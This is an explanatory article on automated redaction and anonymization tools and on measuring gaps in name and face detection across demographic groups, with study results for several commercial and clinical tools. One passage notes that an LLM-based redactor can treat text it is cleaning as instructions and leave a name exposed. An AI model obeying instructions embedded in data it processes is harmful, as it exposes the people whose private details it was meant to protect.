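# Uneven protection from automated redaction and anonymization tools across groups

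## What does a redaction tool do, and where can it fail?

Automated redaction tools are programs that find personal data in text, images or recordings and then delete or disguise it. Personal data, which engineers usually call PII (personally identifiable information), is anything that identifies a person, alone or combined with other information, such as a name, address, account number or face. Checking documents by hand is slow and expensive, so hospitals, prosecutors, companies and AI developers increasingly leave the work to software. The software makes mistakes, and sometimes it makes more of them for some groups than for others. Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) tested three name-masking systems in *Behind the Mask* and found that each one missed the names of some demographic groups significantly more often than those of others.

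Suppose a résumé includes the line "Andre Kowalczyk drove a forklift for Northwind Logistics; for a reference, call Greta Fontaine on 412-555-7310." A simple redaction tool might change this to "PERSON 1 drove a forklift for Northwind Logistics; for a reference, call Greta Fontaine on PHONE 1," replacing his name and the phone number but missing Greta Fontaine's name.

The names and the number come from *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which compared four redaction designs on 100 synthetic résumés. The simplest design looks for the name of the résumé's owner, which the company's own system supplies, and for items that match a few fixed patterns, such as phone numbers and street addresses. It caught every scored item except the referee's name, which it left exposed in all 100 résumés. It missed Greta Fontaine because she is not the résumé's owner and her name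 fits none of the patterns, not because of her ethnicity.

### Finding, then changing

A redaction tool uses a detector to mark the text or image regions that hold personal data, and a second routine to change what the detector marked. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) describes the text version as a word-by-word rule. The tool replaces each word inside a marked span with a placeholder for that type of data and copies every other word unchanged.

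Images go the same way. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, a study from Meta, describe the detector's output as a mask M, a grid with a 1 at every pixel inside a detected face and a 0 everywhere else. If X is the original image, the methods they compare all fit one formula:

output = X × (1 − M) + T(X) × M

The multiplication is done pixel by pixel, and T is the operation that obscures the face. For cropping, T paints the region black. For Gaussian blur, it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and for pixelation it fills each block of the image with that block's average colour. Where M is 0, the original pixels are unchanged, so improving T does nothing for a face that the detector missed. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about text, that if a model fails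 to recognize a name, no later stage can be relied on to protect the person.

Often one piece of software finds the personal data and another determines what happens to it. For example, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model released in April 2026, marks personal data in text (OpenAI, 2026). The system around it then masks, deletes or replaces each marked item, or sends it to a human reviewer.

### How detectors find a name or a face

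The simplest detector is a regular expression, or regex, a fixed description of a string's shape, such as ten digits with optional brackets and dashes. These patterns are fast, with Yashwant and colleagues measuring a median of 0.2 milliseconds per résumé, compared with 13 to 38 for designs that used a language-processing model. Patterns can also use some context. Yashwant and colleagues' date-of-birth pattern removes a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so it leaves years of employment in place. But a pattern follows one country's conventions, and Garza and colleagues note that a pattern for US phone numbers will not fit British ones.

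Names do not follow a fixed pattern, so older redaction tools searched for them using a list. This method catches only the names on the list, in the forms listed. The US Justice Department ran into this limit in early 2026, after it published millions of pages about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with many victims' names still visible. According to Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026), the department then had to run new searches as victims and their lawyers supplied more identifiers, including nicknames and family names.

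Hand-written rules for detecting names can fail on small variations in how names are written. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV-sorting tool in use, describes a rule that checked whether the next word continued a name. A middle initial failed the check, so the tool detected no name in "Ada K. Lovelace". After a repair, the tool removed 96.6% of surnames, 87.9% of phone numbers, and every email address from 300 test CVs.

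Named entity recognition (NER) can catch names without being given a list of them. Developers train a statistical model on text in which annotators have marked the people, places and organizations, and the model then labels new text based on the words and their surroundings. When Yashwant and colleagues added an NER model to their patterns, the share of personal data caught rose from 88.9% to 100%. However, the script that wrote the résumés drew every referee from a pool of five names, and the owner rule already covered the other names, so the test shows only that the model can find five names in one page layout. The model also labelled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person until the researchers added a list of words to ignore.

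Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that appears often in this literature, combines pattern matching with named entity recognition (NER). OpenAI's Privacy Filter also labels text fragment by fragment, using eight categories such as private person and account number. OpenAI says the tool may miss uncommon personal names and regional naming conventions, among other things, and that names rare in the training data may be more likely to be missed.

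Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can find or replace personal data when given a written instruction. They can use context to help tell whether "Jordan" is a colleague or a country, or whether "Will" in a police report is a witness or a verb. But context can also mislead them. Pham and colleagues gave popular LLMs a short passage about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site, whose second sentence mentions a culprit, a clue that Adomite is a person. The models labelled Adomite a substance. It is a real surname, and no such substance exists, though a mineral called adamite does. The researchers also describe a hypothetical meeting transcript in which software hides the name of an employee called Williams but leaves in that of another called Albanir, a rare Brazilian name, because it resembles Albania.

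LLMs also bring two problems that a regex does not have. An LLM can mistake the text it is cleaning for instructions. For example, if a user has asked a writing assistant to "keep the term" Adomite, a privacy tool that processes the conversation later may follow that request and leave the name in. An LLM also rewrites the whole text, so it can alter words that it should have copied. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, describe a safeguard against such alterations in bc2, the LLM-based tool they built for prosecutors. By default, bc2 compares the output with the original, and rejects and retries it if the changes other than redactions exceed a character error rate of 0.1.

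A face detector is a vision model that locates faces in an image, usually by drawing a box around each one. It does not identify whose face it is. CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image links and captions for training AI models, includes these boxes, and its download software blurs the area inside them by default. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of that collection, estimates that at least 100 million images of faces have no box, so the software leaves those faces unblurred.

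### Counting the errors

If a set of documents contains 100 names, a tool might flag 95 items, of which 90 are names and five are something else, perhaps the "jack" in "pallet jack" or the country of Jordan. The tool's recall, the share of names it found, is then 90%. Its miss rate, which research papers usually call the false negative rate, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that were names, is 90 out of 95, or about 95%. The five wrong removals are over-redaction. Some papers report the false discovery rate instead of precision. This is the share of flagged items that were not names, here about 5%.

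Most trained detectors attach a score to each candidate, and the tool removes the candidates whose score clears a cut-off, the decision threshold. Yashwant and colleagues set Presidio's at 0.4. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, as these invented figures for the same 100 names show:

| Threshold | Items flagged | Names among them | Recall | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
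| 0.8 | 82 | 80 | 80% | 20% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 90 | 90% | 10% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 130 | 97 | 97% | 3% | 75% |

Lowering the threshold can only add items, so recall never falls. The model is less confident about the added items, and more of them are wrong, so precision usually drops.

Real figures can be much worse than these. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) covers the cleaning of educational dialogues, where a name may belong to a student or to someone mentioned in the lesson. On a set of deliberately ambiguous names from one platform, a detector alone had a precision of 0.408, so about six in ten of the names it flagged should have stayed. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.574, which implies a recall of about 0.97. Having an LLM review each flag raised precision to 0.899 but left recall at 0.892, so the review preserved much more lesson content but also restored some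 students' names that the detector had correctly flagged.

Which error is worse depends on the use. When a hospital releases records to outsiders, missing a name is clearly worse. But over-redaction also causes harm. In a police report, "black" may describe a suspect or a car, and a prosecutor may need to know the colour of the car.

None of these figures shows whose names were missed. If a tool misses ten of 100 people's names, its recall is 90% whether the misses are spread across everyone or all fall among 20 people who share an ethnic background. A shared threshold can by itself concentrate misses in one group if the model gives that group's names lower scores. Detecting this requires counting misses separately for each group.

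### Removed, and still identifiable

Even a tool that detects everything it should can fail if it hides the information poorly. Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026) reported in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* that readers could double-click some blacked-out passages in the files and see the text underneath. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the exact blurring code and settings can approximately reverse the Gaussian blur in common image software. Assuming this knowledge is generous to the attacker, though some datasets do come with the code.

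More often, redaction fails because of the details left around the removed item. A footballer whose face has been cropped out may still be recognizable from the uniform and number. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched medical records without names to Massachusetts governor William Weld using another, easily obtained source of data. Walia and colleagues tested how accurately someone could predict an arrested person's race from a redacted police report. California law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a report without names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. Removing locations and further physical details as well eliminated 43.1% of the predictive signal left after those redactions. Guessing someone's race reveals much less than identifying them, but leftover context makes both possible.

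Protection can differ between groups in two ways. A detector may miss one group's names or faces more often, which Mansfield and colleagues measured. Or a tool may remove everyone's names equally well but leave details that make members of a small group easier to identify. In a file of hospital records, a first language shared by three patients narrows the search far more than one shared by three thousand. This second gap follows from arithmetic, but its size in practice would have to be measured.

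Redaction, pseudonymization and anonymization are often confused. Redaction is finding personal data and deleting, masking or replacing it. For recordings, SWGDE's *Video and Audio Redaction Guidelines*, from a forensic standards group, define it as intentional removal or concealment. Pseudonymization replaces references to each person with a consistent stand-in, such as PERSON 1. An AI model can then link mentions of the same person, and whoever keeps the key can restore the real names, as the system in the résumé test can. Anonymization is the result when people can no longer reasonably be identified from the data. EU regulators interpret that standard very strictly, and redaction alone often doesn't meet it. OpenAI warns that its Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool".

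### Who depends on these tools

One way a hospital can share patient records for research under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is to de-identify them first, which means removing identifying details. Removing names from patient notes is among the oldest uses of redaction software. California prosecutors used bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Builders of datasets such as CommonPool rely on face detection for more images than any team could check by eye. AI developers also depend on redaction in their own operations. OpenAI uses a customized version of Privacy Filter, and Anthropic's Clio system uses Claude to summarize users' conversations and check the summaries for private details.

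Personal information that a redaction tool misses can be copied to several places. Companies now send customer records and job applications to outside AI models, and each prompt may also be saved in application logs and debugging traces. If the text goes into training data, a model may later reproduce it. Garza and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got language models as early as GPT-2 to output phone numbers and email addresses from their training text.

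The Epstein release shows how much harm missed redactions can do. Lawyers told a New York judge that the release had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims. One woman reported death threats after 51 entries included her private banking information. The Justice Department blamed "technical or human error", and the news reports do not establish that an automated detector was at fault. Associated Press reporters also found a set of more than 100 images of one young woman. Someone had blacked out almost everything in them except the last, so recall on the set was about 99% and her face was still visible.

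## How is a gap in protection between groups measured?

To compare miss rates between groups, a tester has to know where every name in a text is and which group each named person belongs to. Real documents seldom record the group, and they differ in other ways that can affect miss rates. If a tool misses more names in one clinic's notes than in another's, the reason may be the patients' names, or it may be that the notes are longer and messier. Researchers therefore mostly use a name-substitution test, which puts names associated with different groups into the same sentences and compares how often a tool catches them.

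### Building the test

Mansfield and colleagues took 32 lines from real customer-service conversations and replaced the name in each with a placeholder, producing templates such as "Thank you, NAME" and "the order is under NAME".

The researchers then needed names with a known link to a group. Publishing a list of private individuals with their race would expose those people, so the researchers used counts of people by name and group. One set, from US mortgage applications, shows how many applicants with each of about 4,200 given names reported each race or ethnicity. Another, from New York City birth registrations, records the mother's race or ethnicity. The researchers assigned a name to a group if more than 75% of the people with that name were counted in that group. For full names, they used members of Congress, whose backgrounds are public.

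Tools often do worse on rare names, so a raw comparison between groups would mix the effect of a name's rarity with the effect of its origin. In the mortgage list, the average White-associated name had a count of about 41,000, and the average Asian or Pacific Islander name had a count of 488. Mansfield and colleagues therefore drew samples of names with similar frequencies in the 2010 census. The Asian and Pacific Islander names were too rare to share a sample with Black and Hispanic names, so the researchers built a separate set of 441 Asian and Pacific Islander names and 1,000 White-associated names of similar rarity.

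Matching names by rarity shows only what a name's origin adds to the risk of exposure. People with rare names also face the risk that comes from rarity, so an unmatched comparison comes closer to a group's actual risk.

The tester then puts every name into every template and runs the tool. The 441 Asian and Pacific Islander names produce 14,112 sentences, and the group's miss rate is the share of those sentences in which the tool left the name in.

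### One gap, three numbers

On this matched set, Google's Cloud Data Loss Prevention service, as it stood in 2022, missed 51.2% of Asian and Pacific Islander names, 18.6% of White names and 28.6% of all names together. Write these rates as m_A, m_W and m. Researchers summarize such results in several ways:

gap = m_A − m_W = 51.2 − 18.6 = 32.6 percentage points

ratio = m_A / m_W = 51.2 / 18.6 = 2.75

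equality difference = (|m − m_A| + |m − m_W|) / 2 = (22.6 + 10.0) / 2 = 16.3 percentage points

The equality difference is the average distance between each group's miss rate and the overall miss rate. With two groups, the overall rate always lies between the two group rates, so the two distances add up to the gap between the groups, and their average is half that gap. A reader who sees only the equality difference of 16.3 would think the gap is half its actual size.

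Adding more groups can lower the figure further. Suppose a tool misses 10% of the names in nine groups and 30% in a tenth, and each group has the same number of names. The overall rate is 12% and the equality difference is 3.6 points, although the tool misses the tenth group's names three times as often. The formula also doesn't show which group the tool protects less. It would still give 16.3 if the tool had missed the White names instead.

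The formula for equality difference varies between papers. Dixon, Li and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) for software that flags toxic comments, and they added up the distances. Their version gives 32.6 for the Google figures. Mansfield and colleagues divided the sum by the number of groups so that they could compare datasets with different numbers of groups.

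The ratio can also mislead, because its size depends on whether it compares misses or finds. Google's tool found 81.4% of White names and 48.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander names, so it missed Asian and Pacific Islander names 2.75 times as often but found White names only 1.67 times as often. When miss rates are very low, a large ratio can reflect a tiny gap, as with 0.3% against 0.1%. Readers can calculate all of these figures from the two groups' rates.

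Even the overall miss rate depends on the mix of names tested. The test set had more than twice as many White names as Asian and Pacific Islander names. With equal numbers, the same tool would have missed 34.9% of names overall.

A small gap can also come with poor protection for everyone. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reports a name-substitution test on hospital notes. Philter, an open-source rule-based tool, had an equality difference of 0.000 for race, but it left about one name in five exposed, and more than three-quarters of what it flagged as names were something else. The language-processing library flair had a slightly larger difference of 0.006 but found 97.4% of the names, so most patients would be safer with it.

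### From a name to a document

A document usually mentions a person more than once, and one missed mention is enough to expose them. If a tool catches each mention with probability r, and its errors are independent, it misses at least one of n mentions with probability 1 − r^n. The table gives this probability for documents of different lengths.

| Recall per mention | Leak with 1 mention | Leak with 10 mentions | Leak with 50 mentions |
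|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 80% | almost 100% |

If a tool has a recall of 0.95 for one group and 0.85 for another, the chance of a leak differs by 10 percentage points for a single mention and by 40 points for a document with ten independent mentions. As more mentions are added, the gap eventually shrinks because almost every document leaks. At the miss rates in the Google example, at least one of ten independent mentions would leak in 87% of documents with White names and 99.9% of those with Asian and Pacific Islander names, a gap of 13 points.

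Real errors are not independent. A tool that misses a name in one sentence is likely to miss it in the next, because the spelling that caused the error is the same. The CV sorter's failure on middle initials, from *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, is an extreme case. Documents also differ in difficulty. Xiao and colleagues found that recall fell as notes grew longer and named more people, and two of the hardest notes contained long medication records with little context to identify the names. Successes can cluster too. On long police reports, the prosecutors' tool bc2 keeps a list of the people it has already redacted and carries it forward to later parts, which should make it easier to catch them again.

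Suppose a tool misses 5% of name mentions, and each document mentions one name ten times. If the misses are independent, about 40% of documents will leak the name at least once. If the tool instead always or never catches a given name, only 5% of documents will leak, however often each one repeats the name, but people whose names the tool cannot recognize will be exposed in every document that mentions them. A tester therefore cannot work out the document-level leak rate from recall alone.

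The alternative is to count leaking documents directly, as Walia and colleagues did with police reports. They used a stronger language model to look for missed items, then corrected its count with a small random sample that people had labelled.

### Names are not people

Mansfield and colleagues explain how a name-substitution test, which compares names, can show a gap in protection between groups of people. If most people with a certain name belong to one group, and tools miss that name more often than names common in another group, members of the first group bear more of the risk.

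The argument holds for people with distinctive names, but many members of a group have no such name. Only 21 given names in the mortgage list passed the 75% cut-off for Black applicants. *Who Gets Counted* (2026) compares programs that guess race from names and shows how much names overlap between groups. Given only surnames, the program WRU labelled 82.0% of Black voters as White and identified 16.7% correctly. A redaction tool gives a Black man called Michael Johnson the same protection as every other Michael Johnson. The gap between distinctive names is therefore probably wider than the gap between average members of two groups, though it is the right figure for people who have those names.

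Counting every name once gives rare names a lot of weight. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of a century of first names in Israel's population registry. Names shared by more than 100 people covered 91% of the population but made up only 2.93% of the names.

One remedy is to drop the cut-off and weight each name by how many members of the group have it:

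miss rate of group g = sum over all names of (share of g's members with that name × the tool's miss rate on it)

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, studied the same choice for lenders who do not know their applicants' race. In their example, 70 members of group A and 30 of group B live in a rich neighbourhood, and 30 of A and 70 of B live in a poor one. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval gap is 40 points. If an analyst assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighbourhood, the gap appears to be 100 points. If the analyst instead weights each person by their probability of belonging to each group, the estimate is 40 points.

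Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is unbiased in large samples if the outcome does not depend on race once the proxy is known. A template test meets that condition because the tool receives only a name in a fixed sentence. Real documents may not meet it, because the wording around the names can also differ between groups. On real mortgage data, the cut-off method usually overstated the disparity, by an amount that varied strongly with the cut-off, while weighting tended to understate it.

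Testers now have much better counts for this kind of weighting from the Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). It came with tables of first and last names by race and Hispanic origin, including the first census data on first names since 1990. The tables list only names shared by at least 100 people, which cover about 90% of the population, and coverage differs by group. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found no match in the surname table for 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters in North Carolina and Florida voter files, compared with 6 to 11% of White voters. A test that draws on these tables would leave out many of the uncommon names that OpenAI warns its filter may miss.

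Samples with the same number of surnames from each group can still represent the groups unequally. The ten most common surnames in each group cover 14.2% of Hispanic people but 4.4% of White people, according to the Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026).

The census tables also list first and last names separately, so a tester who wants full names has to pair them. Mansfield and colleagues decided against this because the categories are so broad. "Asian and Pacific Islander" includes both Pakistani and Native Hawaiian names, so random pairing would produce full names that hardly anyone has. Broad categories can also hide differences in the results, since a miss rate of 51.2% for the whole category could combine a much higher rate for one community with a modest rate for another.

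Some groups drop out of the measurement. No name in the mortgage list had a strong enough link to American Indian or multiracial applicants, and the congressional data included three Indigenous members, too few for the statistical tests. Gautam and colleagues describe excluding names that are weakly linked to race or gender as selection bias, because it changes the population being studied. They would prefer researchers to stop inferring individuals' race or gender from names at all. That objection does not fully apply to name-substitution tests, which don't guess any individual's race or gender, but selection bias still affects them.

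### Few names, many sentences

Mansfield and colleagues had 20 Black-associated names in their frequency-matched sample, which make 640 sentences when placed in 32 templates. Suppose a tool always misses six of the 20 names and always catches the rest, giving a miss rate of 30%. If the 640 sentences were independent trials, the 95% interval would run from about 26% to 34%. But the sample has only 20 names, and with 20 trials the interval runs from about 15% to 52%.

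Standard errors in this literature can be misleading when many mentions reuse the same few names. Xiao and colleagues report standard errors of around 0.001 on overall recall, roughly what their 116,160 name mentions would give if each were independent. But all those mentions came from 16 sets of names, each with only 20 first names and 20 last names.

The usual significance tests have the same weakness. Mansfield and colleagues calculated each group's average miss rate in each template, then used the Friedman test (or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two groups) to check whether the groups differed consistently across the 32 templates. Because they ran 15 comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.003.

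If a tool processes two groups of 20 names and misses only Prince, but misses it in all 32 templates, the miss rate for Prince's group is 5 points higher in every template. The Wilcoxon test then returns a p-value far below 0.003. That result supports a sound conclusion about these 40 names in similar sentences, but it is almost no evidence about other names from the same groups. To learn about those, a tester can shuffle the group labels among the names and see how often chance alone produces a gap as large. Here every shuffle produces a 5-point gap, so the evidence for a difference between the groups disappears.

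The Google result holds despite this objection. Even if each of the 441 and 1,000 names counts as a single trial, the margin of error on the 32.6-point gap is at most about 5 points.

Small groups also inflate the summary figures. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show why. Suppose a tool misses exactly 10% of names in each of five groups, and a tester tries 20 names from each. By luck the tool will miss one name in one group and four in another. On average the best and worst groups will appear to differ by roughly 15 points, although the true gap is zero. Averaged distances suffer in the same way, because a chance deviation in either direction counts as a positive distance. For the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues give the exact size of the error:

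expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups' rates

Intervals around such a figure are usually computed with the bootstrap, which recalculates the figure on many random resamples of the data. Resampling adds noise to what is already in the data, so the intervals sit too high and often miss the true value. Lum and colleagues propose a variance estimate that subtracts both sources of noise. On a standard income dataset, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups and the corrected one did not. Lum and colleagues also warn against dropping small groups to avoid the problem, since that removes people who may already be at a disadvantage.

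The measured gap depends on the test sentences as much as on the names. The average miss rate ranged from 6% to 100% across Mansfield and colleagues' templates. A template in which a tool misses every name shows no gap, so adding several like it would make the same tool look fairer. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier bias studies without changing their meaning. The resulting changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% drop to a 162% rise. These researchers studied other language tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for name detection.

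Test sentences may also differ from the documents a tool will process. Xiao and colleagues used more realistic text than most studies, 100 real discharge notes averaging 12,893 characters. Swapping names in the notes still produced some mismatches, such as a woman's name next to "Mr." or "son", and most tools did worse on these. Xiao and colleagues argue that tools should handle them anyway, because they can occur in the records of transgender patients.

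Whether results carry over to real text is a bigger question when the test text is fully synthetic. For *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 13,427 test records in 25 languages, and they acknowledge that they have not yet measured whether detectors rank in the same order on real text. Public collections of real text with labeled personal data are too narrow for a full check, and one of the main ones covers only English legal documents.

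### Labelling faces

Photographs have no equivalent of the census name tables, so a tester who wants miss rates by group needs a label for each face. Self-reported race is the best evidence of which group a person belongs to, but testers can usually get it only from volunteers who pose for a dataset, and hardly ever from people in street scenes or pictures from the web. Race is also only a rough guide to how someone looks in a photograph, because skin tone varies widely within every census category. Equal miss rates for Black and White faces could therefore hide a higher rate for people with the darkest skin.

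Annotators can instead look at each image and record the race or skin tone they see. For skin tone, they often use the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, or a similar scale such as the ten-tone Monk scale. This method works for any picture, but the labels are annotators' impressions. Annotators are likely to disagree most about dark, blurred or distant faces, which are also hard for software to detect.

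Software can also calculate skin lightness from the pixels. A common measure is the individual typology angle, arctan((L* − 50) / b*) in degrees, where L* is the lightness of the skin and b* is its position between blue and yellow. Higher angles mean lighter skin. The result is repeatable, but it depends on the lighting as well as the skin, so a pale face in shadow can get the same score as a darker face in the sun. A handheld instrument pressed against the skin avoids this problem, but the person has to be present.

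For face blurring, pixel lightness is the most useful label for finding out why a detector fails, because it describes the detector's input. Self-reported race is better for finding out whether a legally protected group gets less privacy. With either label, people have to mark the faces first, because if the labels come from software that must find a face before measuring it, the faces it misses are left out of the count.

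### What a report should contain

At a minimum, a developer should publish each group's miss rate, the number of different names or faces behind it, and a confidence interval calculated by resampling those names or faces rather than the sentences or images. The report should say which group fares worst and how far it is from the best, both in percentage points and as a ratio. It should also give the share of each group's documents with at least one leak, measured on documents as long as the ones the tool will process. Precision should appear alongside these figures, because a tool that deletes every word misses nothing and so shows no gap between groups. The report should also list the groups that the developer could not test.

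In the Google example, the tool missed 51.2% of Asian and Pacific Islander given names (441 names, margin of error at most 4.7 points) and 18.6% of White ones (1,000 names, at most 2.4 points). The miss rate for Asian and Pacific Islander names was 32.6 points higher, or 2.75 times the rate for White names. There is no separate figure for document-level leaks because each template had a slot for only one name.

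## Whose names do English-language tools miss?

The 32.6-point gap between Asian and White names came from one tool and one set of names in 2022. In most tests of other English-language tools, Asian and Black names also fared worst. But the gaps range from more than 30 points to almost nothing, and a few results are reversed.

*Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Mishra, He and Belli, 2020) was an early test of general name-recognition software rather than redaction tools. It used 15 names for each combination of race and gender, and every system tested recognized White names more often. With so few names, a single name that a system always misses lowers its group's rate by almost seven points. The test also covered only single-word names, partly because full names with demographic labels are hard to find.

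### Three redaction tools in 2022

Mansfield and colleagues tested products that companies use to remove personal data on more than 4,000 names. They chose Amazon Comprehend and Google Cloud Data Loss Prevention because Amazon and Google together held 43% of the cloud market. They also tested Microsoft's free Presidio with a neural name detector from spaCy, a widely used language-processing library.

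Each tool processed every name in the 32 customer-service lines. Two of the four name sets came from the mortgage data and had names of similar rarity in each group. The third came from New York City births between 2011 and 2018 and was not matched for rarity. The fourth contained the names of members of the US Congress and was the only set with surnames. The table gives the miss rates in percent.

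| Name set | Group (number of names) | Google | Amazon | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, set 1 | Black (20) | 18.1 | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| | Hispanic (172) | 12.4 | 28.4 | 24.7 |
| | White (1,000) | 18.5 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| Mortgage, set 2 | Asian and Pacific Islander (441) | 51.2 | 38.2 | 29.2 |
| | White (1,000) | 18.6 | 25.3 | 25.8 |
| New York births | Asian and Pacific Islander (165) | 43.6 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
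| | Black (226) | 56.3 | 28.9 | 32.6 |
| | Hispanic (389) | 34.2 | 20.1 | 21.2 |
| | White (592) | 29.2 | 26.9 | 25.9 |
| Congress, full names | Asian and Pacific Islander (16) | 12.1 | 23.0 | 11.7 |
| | Black (56) | 9.7 | 15.2 | 9.5 |
| | Hispanic (48) | 8.3 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| | White and other (419) | 6.7 | 12.1 | 7.7 |

Three tools and four name sets make 12 pairings. Black or Asian and Pacific Islander names had the highest miss rate in ten of them, and White names had the lowest in eight. (This leaves out the nine Indigenous and multiracial members of Congress, too few to test.)

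The gap is widest when the New York names are split by sex as well as race. Google missed 62.8% of the names linked to Black girls and 25.2% of those linked to White boys, a difference of 37.6 points. With 122 and 265 names in the two groups, the margin of error is only about 10 points, even if Google always caught or always missed each name. Amazon's gap between the same groups was 1.9 points and Presidio's was 7.3. All three tools were given identical names and sentences, so Google's tool must account for much of the 37.6-point gap.

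Some of the results that point the other way are weak. In the first mortgage set, Amazon missed 20.0% of Black names and 21.3% of White ones. The set had only 20 Black names, so each could account for up to five points of the Black rate, and the 1.3-point advantage amounts to about a quarter of a name. Google's advantage for Black names in the same set was only 0.4 points. It was still significant in the study's pairwise test, because that test ranks the groups within each template regardless of how far apart they are. Presidio's 9.5-point disadvantage for Black names in that set calls for the same caution, since it amounts to about two names.

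Other reversals are based on more names. Amazon and Presidio both missed White children's names in New York more often than Hispanic or Asian and Pacific Islander ones, by four to seven points. The ranking of Hispanic names varied by tool and dataset. In the first mortgage set, Google missed them least often of the three groups and Amazon missed them most often, but in the New York set Amazon missed them less often than any other group's names.

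Amazon's miss rate for Asian and Pacific Islander names was also lower in the birth data (21.3%) than in the mortgage data (38.2%). The mortgage list covers adults across the country who applied for a mortgage, while the birth list covers children born in one city within eight years. The mortgage list also includes two-letter names such as My, In and Do, which the tools missed especially often. Mansfield and colleagues see the different results as a reason to test on several lists, since a single list would have made Amazon look either much worse for Asian names or slightly better.

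Google missed an average of 7.3% of the names of members of Congress, compared with 36.8% of the New York given names. Amazon and Presidio also made far fewer errors on the Congress names. The researchers' explanation is that a surname gives a detector a second clue. But legislators also have different given names from children born in the 2010s, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surnames. A cleaner test would run the same given names with and without surnames.

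Using full names did not remove the gap between groups. All three tools did worst on Asian and Pacific Islander members of Congress, and Amazon's tool missed their names almost twice as often as those of White members. That group had only 16 members, though, so one person whose name was always missed would add more than six percentage points to its rate. Presidio's differences between groups in Congress were not significant.

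Gender mattered less than race, and the tools differed in which gender's names they missed more often. In the New York set, Amazon missed slightly more boys' names (25.6% against 23.7%), Google missed more girls' names (39.8% against 33.1%), and Presidio missed both at about the same rate. All three tools had their highest miss rates on names given to both sexes, but the set had only 13 of them.

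### Nine tools on hospital notes

One-line chat messages are unusual in giving a tool little context and few words that it could remove by mistake. Mansfield and colleagues recorded no wrong removals. Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 on long hospital discharge notes, where a tool can both miss names and remove other words by mistake.

They compared three general language libraries (spaCy, Stanza and flair), three commercial services (from Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three tools for removing personal details from medical records (NeuroNER, Philter and MIST). They drew up 16 sets of 20 first names and 20 last names. The sets varied by gender, race, popularity and the decade when the first names were popular. They filled each of 100 note templates ten times from every set, which made 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names.

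Xiao and colleagues compared races using moderately popular names, with first names ranked between 400th and 8,000th in the 2000s. They could not compare races among the most popular names because they linked every name at the top of the US rankings to White people. For the same reason, they tested the effects of popularity and decade on White names only.

The table shows recall and precision for all names combined, then the equality difference (the average distance from overall recall) by race, popularity and gender. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

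| Tool | Recall | Precision | Race | Popularity | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 97.4 | 92.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Microsoft | 96.0 | 66.4 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| NeuroNER | 94.4 | 94.6 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Amazon | 92.5 | 92.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Stanza | 88.1 | 67.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Google | 86.9 | 60.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Philter | 79.4 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| MIST | 75.1 | 47.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
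| spaCy | 62.9 | 91.7 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

The choice of tool mattered much more than the group for most patients. A hospital that moved from spaCy to flair would have cut its missed names from 37.1% to 2.6%, while the average distance between a racial group's recall and the overall rate never exceeds 4.5 points for any tool. That distance looks small partly because it is an average. For NeuroNER, which has an average of 4.5 points, Xiao and colleagues report a largest distance of 8.9 points. This was for Asian names, the only group below the overall rate. Because the four groups had equal numbers of mentions, the other three must average about 3 points above it. NeuroNER's recall was therefore roughly 12 points lower for Asian names than for other names, although its overall recall was 94.4%.

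Stanza also did very badly on Asian names, while MIST did much better on them. All three commercial services found White and Hispanic names more often than Black and Asian ones. The race differences were statistically significant for every tool except Philter, though significance is easy to reach with so many mentions of so few names.

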